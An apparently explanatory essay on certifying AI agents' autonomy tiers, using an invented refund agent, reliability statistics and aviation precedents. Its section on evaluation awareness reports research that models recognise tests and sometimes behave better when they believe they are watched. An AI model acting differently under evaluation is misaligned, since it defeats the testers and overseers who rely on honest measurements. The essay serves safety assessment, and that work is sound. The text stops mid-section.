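# The chicken-and-egg problem in certifying AI autonomy, and what canary deployments can do about it

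## What an autonomy tier is, and why its evidence is missing

An AI agent is a program, usually with a large language model at its centre, that takes actions through software tools, such as issuing a payment, changing a database record or sending an email. Anyone who deploys an agent has to decide how much it may do before a person checks. An autonomy tier is a defined level of independence for one system on one kind of task, determined by when that check happens. Certification is the decision that a system may run at a given tier. A vendor, a customer, an outside body or a regulator may make that decision.

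Certifying the higher tiers is a chicken-and-egg problem. The best evidence that an agent is safe acting alone comes from letting it act alone, but a careful certifier wants that evidence before certifying it. Operators try to get around this with a canary deployment, in which they run the new tier on a small share of real work, monitor it, and expand or reverse it depending on the results.

### Four tiers and a refund agent

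In an invented example, a retailer's agent handles 20,000 refund decisions a day. When a customer reports that a kettle arrived broken, the agent reads the order history and the refund policy, then proposes to pay, to refuse or to ask for a photograph. An employee approves each decision before it takes effect. The retailer's managers now propose to let the agent act without that approval, which would move it up a scale of four autonomy tiers.

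| Tier | What the agent does | What the employee does | When the employee can catch a mistake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Suggests | Drafts a recommendation | Decides, and issues the refund | Before the money moves |
| Acts after approval | Prepares the refund and issues it once the employee agrees | Approves or rejects each one | Before the money moves |
| Acts, with review afterwards | Issues the refund at once | Reads every decision later, say the next day | After the money has moved |
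| Acts alone, with sampled audits | Issues the refund at once | Reads a sample, say one in 100 | After the money has moved, and only if the sample includes it |

The biggest step is from approval to later review, because an employee can then repair a mistake but no longer prevent it. The managers' proposal understandably skips the review tier, since reading 20,000 decisions the next day takes about as much labour as approving them.

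Published frameworks divide autonomy into tiers differently. *Soei* (2026), a framework for coding agents, has five levels. At the lowest, the human applies every change by hand. At an intermediate level, the human reviews only what the software could not verify, and at the highest, the human sets a policy and reads audits. *The Digital Apprentice* (Weber and Taneja, 2026) assigns tiers skill by skill, so the same agent can work alone at one job and need approval for everything at another.

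*Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines autonomy as the extent to which an agent is designed to operate without its user's involvement, and treats it as a design decision separate from capability. The refund agent could keep the same model, prompts and tools at every tier. Only the employee's role has to change, and that change is why a record from one tier is hard to apply to the next.

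### Who certifies, and what they ask for

A customer that certifies its own agent can start from its approval record. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026) repeats a rule from one practitioner's article that a type of action should be promoted once people approve about 95% of proposals unmodified, while actions that are irreversible or could do wide damage should always require approval. The 95% is the practitioner's own figure and isn't based on measurement. The retailer's agent could meet it even if people corrected 1,000 of its decisions a day, and the rule treats a refund that is two dollars short the same as one paid to a thief.

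Weber and Taneja require more before promoting an agent. The rate at which people correct it must be lower than it was three evaluation windows earlier and below a fixed ceiling. Where a validated quality scorer exists, enough of the outputs must pass it. A human must then authorise the promotion on the record, whereas demotion is automatic. Weber and Taneja acknowledge that a low correction rate can mean either that the agent is competent or that the reviewer has stopped checking.

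People sometimes raise an agent's tier by habit, without anyone certifying it. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that newer users of Claude Code, the company's coding agent, automatically approved every action in roughly 20% of sessions. Among users with 750 sessions, the figure was over 40%. Experienced users also interrupted the agent more often, so they had probably changed how they supervised it rather than stopped.

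Outside bodies ask mostly about controls. According to the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, an assessment for AIUC-1, a certification scheme for AI agents, takes about four to eight weeks and usually starts with a company's riskiest agents. The assessors gather policies, technical documentation, safeguards and testing procedures, then help the company close the gaps. The scheme combines this audit with adversarial testing, according to BSI's *AIUC Agentic AI Certification*. All of this is useful, but a company could assemble it for an agent that has never acted without approval.

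How much evidence a certifier should demand depends on what the agent can do. In *CAGE-1*, an independent technical report, Sure (2026) says that a finance agent that can initiate refunds, which is nearly the retailer's own case, needs stronger evidence than a support agent that summarises public FAQs.

### Certificates for a level, and tiers for a deployment

Feng and colleagues propose a certificate for autonomy itself. They distinguish five levels by the user's role: operator, collaborator, consultant, approver and observer. An operator drives the work and calls on the agent for help. An approver hears from the agent only when it gets stuck, needs a password or wants sign-off on a consequential action. An observer can only read the logs and press an emergency off-switch.

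An autonomy certificate would state the highest of these levels at which an agent may operate, given its model, prompts, tools and environment. To get one, the developer gives a third party a working copy of the agent and an "autonomy case", a documented argument that the agent behaves at the claimed level and no higher. The third party, which could be a government body such as the UK AI Security Institute or a nonprofit AI evaluator such as METR, runs private tests and then issues the certificate or asks for a revised agent or case. If the developer later adds a tool or moves the agent to a new environment, the certificate can lapse and need renewal.

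The third party here certifies a ceiling on the agent's autonomy. Feng and colleagues model the autonomy case on the safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe in a given setting, but they state that an autonomy case proves the agent's autonomy level, not its safety. With an approver-level certificate, the retailer would know, as far as the tests could establish, that its agent stops and asks before consequential actions, but not how many refunds the agent gets wrong when it doesn't ask. The ceiling is still useful, because any safety argument that relies on a person's judgement fails if the agent doesn't consult that person. Someone other than the certifier has to supply the rest of the safety argument.

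*Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (Hsu, Bankhwal and colleagues, 2026), a working draft for banks and insurers, proposes attaching the tier to the place where a product runs rather than to the product itself. It defines each tier by what the agent does and by who takes over when the agent cannot continue.

| Tier | What the agent does | Who takes over |
|---|---|---|
| T0 | Reads or suggests; a person does the task | Nobody needs to |
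| T1 | Helps with single actions that a person starts one at a time | The person |
| T2 | Carries out a task of several steps; a person approves every material action | The person |
| T3 | Handles the whole task within set limits, and asks for help when unsure or when a defined hazard appears | The person, after a handoff |
| T4 | Acts within set limits without approval; software blocks anything outside them | The system, by going into a tested safe state |

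The label U marks deployments whose limits or fallback nobody has specified. The refund agent is nominally at T2, and its managers want it at T4.

In this scheme the tier belongs to a deployment, which means a particular model version with particular tools, credentials, settings and surroundings, and a named owner. The same product poses a different risk with live credentials than it does in a sandbox with read-only access. Hsu and colleagues therefore hold that a vendor's certification is not enough to settle the tier, though a customer may file it as supporting evidence.

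They also classify a deployment by how it actually runs when that differs from its settings. A deployment counts as T2 only if its approval log shows people taking time, editing some proposals and rejecting others. An institution can test this by slipping in harmless wrong proposals and counting how many the reviewers catch. If reviewers approve by reflex, the deployment is at T3, whatever its settings. If ten employees share the retailer's approvals on eight-hour shifts, each handles 2,000 a day, or about one every 14 seconds. At that rate, the retailer may already be running at a higher tier than it thinks.

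However, even the strongest assurance in the proposal relies on tests. At Level 1 the institution compiles its own documents, at Level 2 it runs scenarios against its own agent, and at Level 3 an independent assessor runs them. Hsu and colleagues list the gap between test and production as one of the scheme's limitations.

### The loop

The retailer still lacks the number it most wants, which is the mishap rate at the new tier. A mishap is a harmful event of the kind the certifier cares about, such as a payment to a fraudster or an honest customer turned away. The difficulty goes in a circle:

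1. To approve the agent for acting alone, the retailer needs to know how often it causes mishaps when acting alone.
2. That rate shows only where nobody intercepts the agent's errors.
3. At present employees intercept them, so there is no such operation to measure.
4. Somebody must therefore run the agent alone before the evidence for approving it exists.

*PegasusAI Studio* (2026), for example, describes a system whose agents help scientists run computing workflows. A person still approves every workflow submission. The designers would let an action such as resubmitting a repaired job run unattended only if evidence showed that it works reliably without human correction. They plan to get that evidence from logged failures and feedback, but for now those logs contain only submissions that a person reviewed first.

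The problem is older than AI agents. *Stochastic Modeling of Road Hazards on Intersections and their Effect on Safety* (2025) notes that civil aviation faced it in the 1990s, when regulators required far more safety than an affordable amount of test operation could demonstrate. Developers of self-driving cars later faced it too. In *Positive Trust Balance for Self-Driving Car Deployment*, Koopman and Wagner (2020) expect that analysis, simulation and testing together would still leave unacceptable uncertainty before deployment. They add that repeating full-scale road trials for each software update would probably be unaffordable. They ask for a well-founded expectation of safety before deployment instead of conclusive proof, and the operator then strengthens that expectation with operating data.

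The somebody in step 4 is usually the customer, in this case the retailer. It is responsible for the refunds, owns the order histories and payment system, and loses money when a payment is wrong. A vendor can build a mock shop with mock shoppers, but it cannot easily reproduce 20,000 real claims a day from people who may have a reason to lie. A model's supplier cannot simply watch from a distance either. Anthropic reports that it has no reliable way to link separate requests from customers' software into sessions, and that an agent that looks unsupervised to it may have a human reviewer further along.

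Sometimes the vendor is its own first customer, meaning whoever runs a tier before operating evidence for it exists. Anthropic's own staff use Claude Code, and between August and December 2025 their average number of interventions per session fell from 5.4 to 3.3, while the success rate on their hardest tasks doubled. A company that sells refund agents seldom has a large shop to try them in. Whoever goes first, the shoppers are bystanders who bear part of the risk without being asked.

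### What nobody knows beforehand

We can estimate the mishap rate from the approval log by counting each proposal that employees rejected as a mishap that would otherwise have happened. This estimate is fair for common and visible errors. For other errors it fails for three separate reasons, and fixing one does little to fix the others.

Rare harms may not have occurred yet. If one decision in a million did serious damage, the retailer would meet it about once in 50 days at full volume, so a fortnight without one would be no reassurance. In *Assessing Safety-Critical Systems from Operational Testing*, Zhao, Salako and colleagues (2020) use the example of autonomous vehicles to warn that confidence in very low failure rates may require an infeasible amount of failure-free operation. The retailer's high volume helps, since a year under approval yields 7.3 million proposals, but it learns of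 a rare bad one only if an employee recognised it in those 14 seconds.

Records from the approval period also don't show how the agent behaves alone, because they describe the agent and the employee together. When an employee rejects a proposal, a chain of errors stops there. Without the employee, simple errors can compound over many steps, as Feng and colleagues point out. The kind of failure changes too. *Large Language Models for Agentic NetOps and AIOps* (2026), which covers agents for network and IT operations, identifies the main harms at low autonomy as wasted time and misleading advice, and at high autonomy as unsafe changes, late rollback and actions that are hard to audit. This is a qualitative judgement without measurements, but it fits the refund case reasonably well. Shoppers also adapt. A fraudster who discovers that no employee reads the claims can send the same false story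 500 times, and no log from the approval period contains that attack.

The retailer also cannot tell how well it would notice and repair the damage. Under approval, an employee can reject a bad refund with one click. Once the agent acts alone, the money is gone before anyone checks. Customers whom the agent wrongly refuses may complain, but those it overpays mostly won't. Suppose a fault affects 20 refunds a day and auditors read one decision in 100. On average, their sample will include an affected refund once every five days, after about 100 bad payments, and the auditor still has to recognise the error. Hsu and colleagues class payment execution as irreversible, and for T4 they want evidence that the system can halt a dangerous action, limit the damage and roll changes back. They argue that a T4 deployment with these safeguards may be safer than a T3 one whose human fallback is unreliable.

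## How much operation a claim needs

A testable safety claim specifies six things: the version, the task, the operating conditions, the kind of harm, the highest acceptable rate and the confidence level. The statement that the refund agent is "safe enough to act alone" is too vague to test. The retailer could instead claim, with 95% confidence, that the agent as configured on 1 March makes a harmful error in at most 1 in 10,000 decisions when it decides refund requests for household goods from domestic customers without prior approval. A harmful error is a wrong payment or a wrong refusal that costs someone more than $50.

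| Part | In the retailer's claim | What can go wrong without it |
|---|---|---|
| Version | Model, prompts, tools and settings on 1 March | The vendor changes the model, and the retailer credits the new one with the old one's record |
| Task | Claims for household goods | A clean record on kettles becomes the case for phones, which thieves prefer |
| Operating conditions | Domestic customers, no prior approval | A quiet February stands in for the week after Christmas |
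| Kind of harm | A wrong decision costing over $50 | A refund a few cents short could fail the trial |
| Highest rate | 1 in 10,000 decisions | Nobody can say whether the trial failed |
| Confidence level | 95% | A hundred clean decisions look like proof |

It is hard to keep the version fixed, because vendors keep updating their agents. In *Validation of Ultra-High Dependability for Software-based Systems*, Littlewood and Strigini (1993) point out that a repair can introduce a new fault, and that there is no upper limit on how much worse a bad repair can make a program. They see no remedy except running the repaired program for a long time. In a later talk, *Trustworthy quantitative arguments for the safety of AVs*, Strigini considers a car with a long accident-free record that receives an upgrade meant to make it safer. It seems crazy to him to treat it as a car with no experience, but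 he also asks how much the old record proves. Zhao and colleagues use conservative Bayesian inference to carry over part of such a record, provided the assessor can justify some belief about how the two versions compare. If the assessor can't, the retailer should restart its count when the model changes.

Operating conditions matter for a similar reason. The same operating system can be far more reliable at one site than at another, and Littlewood and Strigini knew of no way to use a record from one environment to predict reliability in another. They also advise choosing the unit of exposure carefully. Flight-control failures are most likely at take-off and landing, so a rate per flight may be more sensible than a rate per hour. For refunds, the natural unit is the decision, though a retailer worried about losses on expensive goods might count refund decisions on those goods separately.

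### The zero-failure rule

Let p be the highest acceptable rate. If the agent's true rate is exactly p, each decision has a chance of 1 − p of being clean. If the decisions are also independent of each other, the chance of n clean ones in a row is (1 − p)^n. The retailer wants an agent this bad to pass the trial no more than 5% of the time, so it needs

(1 − p)^n ≤ 0.05.

Taking logarithms gives n ≥ ln 0.05 / ln(1 − p). The top of that fraction is about −3, and for small p the bottom is about −p, so n must be at least about 3/p, which statisticians call the rule of three. For a limit of 1 in 10,000, the rule gives 30,000 clean decisions, and the exact answer is 29,956.

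The 3 changes with the confidence level. At 99% it becomes 4.6, so the retailer needs 46,000 decisions. At 50% it becomes 0.7, so the retailer needs only 7,000. *Driving to Safety*, a 2016 report on driverless cars by Kalra and Paddock for the research organisation RAND, says the car industry sometimes accepts 50% for vehicle components.

Zhao and colleagues explain that the 95% means a clean run this long would happen at most 5% of the time if the true rate were above the limit. It doesn't mean that an agent with a clean run has a 95% chance of being good. Suppose 100 retailers each try an agent, and 90 of the agents are just over the limit while ten never err. All ten good agents pass, along with four or five of the bad ones, so nearly a third of the agents that pass are bad. Calculating the probability that a particular agent is good also requires an estimate of how likely that was before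 the trial.

A trial can allow for a mishap or two if it runs longer. With one allowed, the retailer adds the chance of exactly one mishap to the chance of none and requires the total to stay at or below 5%:

(1 − p)^n + np(1 − p)^(n−1) ≤ 0.05.

This gives n of about 4.7/p, and allowing two mishaps raises it to about 6.3/p.

| Mishaps allowed | Decisions for a limit of 1 in 10,000 | Decisions for a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 | Chance of passing if the true rate is half the limit | Chance of passing if it is a tenth of the limit |
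|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30,000 | 3.0 million | 22% | 74% |
| 1 | 47,400 | 4.7 million | 31% | 92% |
| 2 | 63,000 | 6.3 million | 39% | 97% |

The two right-hand columns show the drawback of a short trial. An agent twice as good as it needs to be will usually fail the zero-mishap version, so a vendor with a merely adequate agent should want a longer trial.

The retailer has to choose a row before it starts. Suppose it plans for no mishaps in 30,000 decisions, sees one, and then extends the trial to 47,400. An agent whose mishap rate is exactly at the limit now has two ways to pass, so its chance of passing rises from 5% to about 7.6%. Further extensions would raise it again.

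A decision also counts as clean only if someone would have noticed any harm it caused. If reviewers catch four in five harmful errors, the retailer needs 37,500 decisions instead of 30,000. If the only check is auditors reading one decision in 100, it needs 3 million. During the trial, employees should therefore review every decision afterwards, which is the tier the managers wanted to skip. On 5% of traffic, that means 1,000 reviews a day. This is half the number each employee now approves, but a review thorough enough to count takes longer than the 14 seconds spent on each approval.

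The calculation is least reliable for fraud, because it assumes that mishaps are independent and occur at a constant rate. Zhao and colleagues accept that assumption as a workable approximation for many driving studies. It fails when a thief repeats a story that works, because a month without bad payments can then be followed by a burst of them.

### Harmful errors and grave errors

At 1% of traffic, the retailer's agent makes 200 decisions a day on its own, so it takes 150 days to make 30,000 decisions. At 5%, it takes 30 days. Both trials are practical, but a retailer worried about seasonal differences might prefer the slower one because it covers more of the year.

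The retailer also fears a much worse error, in which the agent sends a large refund to a thief who has taken over a customer's account. It sets a limit of 1 in 1,000,000 for this class of error, so it now needs 3 million clean decisions, which is 150 days of all its traffic. At 5% of traffic, the same trial would last more than eight years.

A small trial therefore cannot certify the grave class. After 30,000 decisions without a grave error, the retailer can claim only that the rate is below 1 in 10,000, which at full volume would still allow two a day. Even an agent with ten times the acceptable rate of grave errors would have about a 74% chance of making none in those 30,000 decisions. To gather 3 million decisions in any reasonable period, the retailer would have to give the agent all its traffic, which would mean deploying the tier it was trying to certify.

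### Matching a human, and beating one

Driverless cars raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In 2013 there were 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles driven on American roads. Kalra and Paddock calculate that driverless cars would have to cover 275 million miles without a death to show, at 95% confidence, that their rate is no higher. A fleet of 100 cars driving day and night at 25 miles per hour would need about 12.5 years to cover that distance. Waymo, the largest American operator, had driven a little over 20 million miles by 2020, and has driven many more since.

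Claims about more common harms require far less driving. Reported injuries occur at a rate of 77 per 100 million miles, so the same fleet would need to drive 3.9 million miles without one, which would take two months. For reported crashes, it would need 1.6 million miles without one, or one month. These figures are lower bounds because they assume that no such event occurs. A fleet exactly as safe as human drivers would average three deaths over 275 million miles, with only a 5% chance of none.

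Showing that a system is better than people takes much more exposure than showing that it meets a limit. Kalra and Paddock find that the cars would need to drive about 11 billion miles, which would take the same fleet 500 years, to have an 80% chance of demonstrating a 20% lower death rate. Over that distance, human driving would produce about 124 deaths and the better cars about 99. Counts of that size vary by about ten in either direction by chance, so the two would be hard to tell apart over a much shorter distance. If the cars were only 5% better, they would need 215 billion miles.

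Even these figures leave out uncertainty about the human rate. One year's deaths give only an estimate of the underlying rate, people fail to report many injuries and crashes, and driving keeps getting safer. The American death rate was 1.73 per 100 million miles in 1994. Allowing for this uncertainty would raise the required mileage further. But Kalra and Paddock mention that a test for "not much worse" than human drivers could need fewer miles, if the public would accept cars that are probably better but might be slightly worse.

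Suppose the retailer's employees make a harmful error in 1 in 10,000 decisions, and the managers want to show that the agent makes 20% fewer. By the same formula, they need about 1.2 million decisions, 40 times as many as for the fixed limit. At 5% of traffic, collecting them would take more than three years. The managers would also have to measure the employees' error rate separately, because the approval log records when an employee disagreed with the agent, not when the employee was wrong. A fixed limit is the better choice for a first trial if someone can justify the limit chosen.

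### Rates too low to test

Some industries need failure rates too low for any trial to establish. Civil airliners are usually required to have less than one catastrophic failure per billion hours. Littlewood and Strigini note that even at that rate, a single system has about a 10% chance of causing at least one such failure in a fleet of 1,000 aircraft flying for 30 years, and an aircraft has many systems.

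Butler and Finelli calculated the testing time for a similar target at NASA in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability* (1991). A system with a one-in-a-billion chance of failing on a ten-hour flight fails about once in 10 billion hours. Testers with one copy would wait more than a million years, on average, to see it fail. With 10,000 copies they would wait 114 years, and a single failure would still give a poor estimate of the rate.

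Engineers had hoped to shorten the wait by finding and fixing bugs, then extrapolating the improvement. Butler and Finelli applied this to six experimental programs and found that removing the last necessary bug would take 19 to 66 years, even with tests running 1,000 times faster than real operation. Littlewood and Strigini explain that progress slows because frequent faults show up first, so the remaining faults are rarer and removing each one helps less. In data from some large systems, about a third of the faults each caused an error only once every 5,000 years of running.

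Another idea was to have separate teams write three versions of a program and let the versions vote. If each version fails once in a million runs and the failures are independent, at least two will fail on the same run about three times in a trillion. However, versions written by different teams can fail on the same difficult input. To show that the failures are independent, testers would have to measure joint failures, which are as rare as the system failures they already couldn't measure. Butler and Finelli's 1993 journal article, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, reaches the same conclusion for ordinary software and for software with this kind of redundancy.

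Littlewood and Strigini show more generally that, for an observer with no prior belief about a program's failure rate, a program that has run without failure for a period t has a t / (t + s) chance of surviving a further period s. The odds of another failure-free period of the same length are therefore even. By the same formula, a retailer with 30,000 clean decisions and no other evidence has only an 18% chance of a clean first week at full volume. Confidence in a much longer clean run has to come mostly from what the observer already had good reason to believe.

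Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, say that the lowest failure probability anyone can support depends on the system and on how much evidence people can feasibly collect. They reject a common reading of the earlier work, that it sets a fixed limit such as 1 in 10,000. At 20,000 decisions a day, the retailer could support a claim of 1 failure in a million decisions in five months, but a claim of 1 in a billion would take about 400 years.

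Civil aviation handles the problem by applying the numerical requirement to the aircraft but not to its software. Its guidance for airborne software, DO-178B, sets no error rate because the available methods for estimating one "do not yield results in which confidence can be placed". Developers instead follow prescribed practices, which are stricter for software whose failure would be more serious. According to *New Challenges In Certification For Aircraft Software*, authorities certify software only as part of a complete aircraft or engine.

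This approach leaves the failure rate unknown. *Design for Validation*, a NASA paper, quotes the head of avionics at Britain's Civil Aviation Authority conceding that the authority could not fully verify the software of the Airbus A320, which it had certified. Some defenders of DO-178B use Littlewood and Strigini's own argument to say that certifiers cannot demand a demonstration nobody can give. In their 2011 article, Littlewood and Strigini answer that good practice doesn't guarantee a very low failure rate, and that the industry has collected little hard evidence of how much the practices help.

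Under a 1991 draft guide from the British nuclear regulator, which Littlewood and Strigini cite, a safety analysis could never assume that critical software fails less often than once in 10,000 demands. A plant that needed a lower failure rate had to get the further reduction from separate safety mechanisms. A rate of one in 10,000 can be tested, since 30,000 demands without a failure would support it at 95% confidence.

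The retailer could borrow the nuclear approach for its grave errors. A separate, simple program could hold any refund to a card or bank account other than the one that paid for the order. If that program misses at most 1 in 100 of the agent's grave errors, the agent only has to keep them below 1 in 10,000 decisions, which 30,000 decisions can support. About 300 staged thefts without a miss would support the program's 1-in-100 limit at the same confidence level. The staged thefts would have to resemble real ones, though, because a thief who can also change the payment details on the order would get past both the agent and the program.

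## Evidence that can be gathered before the tier runs

Before the refund agent pays anyone unsupervised, the retailer can gather evidence in four steps, each closer to real use. It can first test the agent in a mock shop, where everything except the agent is simulated, and then run it on last year's claims, which are real but already settled. Next, in shadow mode, the agent records what it would do with live claims, but its decisions don't take effect. Finally, the agent can propose decisions that take effect once an employee approves them, and the retailer can study the log of approved proposals. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026), a guide to learned control software, recommends much the same sequence, with a canary deployment after shadow mode.

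However, evidence from conditions close to real use may still show little about how the agent behaves when acting alone. The mock shop is the least realistic of the four, but it is the only one where the agent acts without a check and then has to deal with the consequences.

### Simulation and sandbox tests

A sandbox is a closed copy of the agent's working environment. The retailer would fill it with invented orders, a payment system that moves no money, and shoppers played by testers or another language model. When the agent asks for a photograph of the broken kettle, the mock shopper sends one, which may show a different kettle. The agent pays or refuses, and the shopper complains or tries again. *AI Sandboxes* (2026) points out that a fixed benchmark doesn't test this kind of feedback, while a simulation does but introduces modelling errors.

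Testers can also stage dangers that are rare in real operation, such as 300 account thefts in an afternoon. These tests show the retailer how often the agent pays a thief when one appears, but not how often it would pay thieves per 10,000 real decisions, because the testers chose how many thieves to include. The sandbox also contains only the tricks that somebody thought of. *Towards trustworthy agentic AI* (2026) recommends combining automated attacks, for breadth, with human attackers, for depth. That makes the list of tricks longer, but repeating the tests, even a million times, doesn't add the tricks that nobody imagined.

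The scoring can mislead too. *Trust Before Autonomy* (Angelidis, Evangelatos and colleagues, 2026) re-examined twelve published benchmarks for agents that analyse maps and satellite images. On one, GPT-4o chose the right tool in 67.7% of steps but correctly answered only 9.8% of the queries about optical images. On another, an agent framework was scored as succeeding at 79.7% of tasks, although only 25.4% of its tool calls were correct. The retailer should therefore score whether the right shopper got the right amount, not whether the workflow ran to the end.

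Only one of the twelve benchmarks repeated its runs. Angelidis and colleagues want testers to run each task several times and estimate the chance that k independent runs would all be correct. If c of n runs were correct, the estimate is

C(c, k) / C(n, k),

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k runs out of n. Suppose the agent decides a particular claim correctly in nine runs out of ten. For k = 5, the estimate is 126/252, or one half. A tester who ran the claim once would probably have marked it as solved.

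On a disaster-mapping benchmark, the best of five agents trailed an expert-made sequence of steps by 7 percentage points on tasks that needed two or three tool calls and by 56 points on tasks that needed eleven or more. A sandbox that tests only one-step refunds would not reveal this kind of decline on longer tasks.

### When the model can tell it is a test

Relying on a sandbox result also means assuming that the agent behaves the same way in a test as at work. Researchers call a model's ability to tell the two apart "evaluation awareness." *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i et al., 2026) tested whether twelve models could tell which of 746 transcripts came from tests and which from real use. Given one of each, the weakest models would rank the test as more test-like about 76% of the time, and the strongest, Claude Opus 4.6, about 89%. Guessing would give 50%. Within each company's line of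 models, the newest scored highest.

This shows that models can recognise tests when asked, but not that they behave differently as a result. The evidence on that is mixed. *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, describes an experiment from Anthropic's system card for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the experimenters suppressed internal features associated with fake or suspicious content, the model's outputs mentioned being tested much less and the model misbehaved more. Bharadwaj summarises work by the company Goodfire and the UK AI Security Institute, which found that the outputs of newer open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, mention being tested more often, and that this inflates the models' measured safety.

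On the other side, Knecht and colleagues inserted remarks about being tested into the written reasoning of eight open-weight models, and removed such remarks where they occurred naturally, but the models' answers changed little (*Verbalised evaluation awareness in language models has…*, 2026). A 2025 experiment by Sheshadri and colleagues, cited in *Evaluation Awareness Beyond English* (2026), found compliance gaps of more than one percentage point in only five of 25 models.

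Knecht and colleagues warn that their result may not hold for closed models or for awareness that a model never puts into words. Models do seem to have such unspoken awareness. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from real ones using the internal activations of each of six models. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) reports that an outside evaluator declined to issue an alignment assessment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

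The direction of the bias is also hard to predict. Li and colleagues note that a model may behave well because it detects a test, or badly because it detects that its actions have no consequences. *Not All Eval-Awareness is Equal* reports that Qwen3-32B's compliance was 24 to 46 percentage points higher when the model's reasoning described a test of its abilities than when it described a test of its boundaries. The refund agent could therefore be too generous in a mock shop that looks like a skills test and too strict in one that looks like a fraud test.

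The retailer can check for this fairly cheaply. It copies 1,000 real claims into the sandbox, gives half of them obviously staged details, such as a shopper named Test User 14, and compares the refusal rates of the two halves. If the rates differ, the retailer needs to correct the sandbox results or make the sandbox more convincing. Replay and shadow mode should be less affected because their inputs are real.

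### Replay of past cases

In a replay, the retailer runs the agent on old claims and compares its decisions with the outcomes. Angelidis and colleagues propose this for agents that map disasters, because public archives hold the dated request, the images available at the time and the map analysts delivered. They found no published replay or shadow-mode study of such an agent.

Replay lets the retailer score the agent against facts that weren't known on the day of the claim. Six months later, for example, a bank dispute or a fraud investigation may have shown that an employee paid a thief. The retailer can also select rare cases. If its archive holds 300 known account thefts, it can use them instead of staged thefts to test the agent or the program that holds suspicious payments.

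A replay can easily mislead if the file includes a note added after the decision, such as "account reported stolen", because the note gives the agent the answer. It can also mislead if the vendor tuned the agent on the same claims, since a good score may not carry over to new ones. The retailer should restore each file to its state at the moment of decision and withhold the most recent months of claims from the vendor.

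Even a clean replay can't test the agent beyond the point where it departs from the record. Suppose an employee paid for a kettle at once, but the agent would ask for a photograph first. The archive contains no photograph, so nobody can say what the agent would have decided after seeing one. The archive also contains only discovered thefts, all by thieves who were trying to fool an employee rather than an agent.

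### Shadow mode

In shadow mode, employees would decide each claim without seeing the agent's answer. At 20,000 claims a day, the retailer would have 30,000 shadow decisions in a day and a half.

An agent at the limit of 1 in 10,000 would make about three harmful errors in those decisions, and the retailer still has to find them. If the agent and the employees disagree on 4% of claims, the retailer has 1,200 cases to settle, which would take 100 hours at five minutes each.

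The other 28,800 claims, on which the agent and the employee agreed, are harder to check because a forged photograph can fool both. If a senior employee rechecks 1,000 of these claims and finds no shared error, the rate of shared errors could still be as high as 3 in 1,000 at 95% confidence. At that rate, the 28,800 claims would contain 86 errors, but the limit allows about three in total. Shadow mode can therefore find common errors quickly, but it can't show that the error rate is within the 1-in-10,000 limit unless somebody rechecks nearly every claim.

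| Error by the refund agent | Number expected in 30,000 shadow decisions | Would the retailer find it? |
|---|---|---|
| Misreads the returns deadline, 1 in 1,000 | 30 | Yes, wherever the employee read it correctly |
| Harmful error at the limit, 1 in 10,000 | 3 | Only if the employee decided differently |
| Large refund to an account thief, 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.03 | Almost certainly none occurs |
| Pays twice because the payment system was slow to reply | 0 | No, because the agent sends no payments |
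| Pays a thief who returns with the same story 500 times | 0 | No, because the agent never paid the first claim |

The events in the last two rows can't occur in shadow mode, because the world never reacts to what the agent does. For the same reason, some claims that need several steps can't be finished. If the agent would request a photograph for 6,000 of the 30,000 claims and employees ask for one in only half of those, 3,000 claims end without a decision to score. The retailer could give the agent an invented photograph or a fake message that the payment went through, but it would then be running a simulation.

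Shadow mode finds faults that a sandbox misses. *Governed Capability Evolution* (2026) describes an experiment on upgrades to embodied agents, which are programs that control physical machines such as robots. Sandbox tests found 60% of the faults detected before activation, and shadow mode found the other 40%. Unstable retries never appeared in the sandbox because they depended on live timing. These percentages leave out any fault that both methods missed.

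*Mechanizing the User's Eye* (2026) describes a tool that watches the output of a working AI agent for faults. On its first day in shadow mode, the tool raised a false alarm about repeated star ratings that were legitimate. The alarm would have recurred daily, so the developers fixed the rule the same day, and 26 days without an alarm followed. Fixing it in shadow mode took little effort. But 26 clean days only support the claim that alarms occur on fewer than about one day in nine, and since the tool raised no alarms in that time, they don't show whether it would catch a real fault.

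### Approval records

Approval records have an advantage over shadow mode because they include the shopper's responses to the agent. If the agent asks for a photograph and an employee approves the request, the shopper sends one and the agent has to judge it. The retailer can also follow claims to the end and see which payments the bank later disputed.

The usual summary of these records is the approval rate, which measures how often employees agree with the agent. Suppose the agent makes 20,000 proposals a day, of which 400 are bad. Careful employees reject 320 of the bad ones and none of the good ones, so the approval rate is 98.4% and 80 bad decisions get through. Later the same employees are tired and reject only 80 bad proposals. Now 320 bad decisions get through, but the approval rate rises to 99.6%, so anyone who promotes agents by approval rate would think this one had improved.

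Angelidis and colleagues argue that a person can check only what the system shows. If it doesn't show its evidence and how uncertain it is, they say, oversight of a long chain of steps turns into rubber-stamping. They propose that an agent cite its evidence for each claim so that an analyst can re-run the step. The refund agent could similarly show the delivery record and the policy clause it relied on, though an employee with 14 seconds per decision has little time to read them.

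The harmless wrong proposals that Hsu and colleagues suggest slipping into the queue can help correct the count of real errors. If employees catch 20 of 100 planted errors and reject 80 real ones in a day, that day's total of real errors is probably about 80 / 0.2, or 400. The estimate is rough, since chance variation in the planted sample alone gives a range of about 280 to 600. It also assumes that the planted errors are as hard to spot as the real ones, which may not hold if the real ones include kinds that nobody knows to plant.

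### How the Boeing 777 entered service without a service record

Aviation regulators have faced a similar decision about how much independence to give a new machine. American rules generally keep twin-engine airliners within an hour's flying time of an airport, in case an engine fails. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) can authorise routes that go farther from an airport under a scheme called ETOPS (extended operations with two-engine airplanes).

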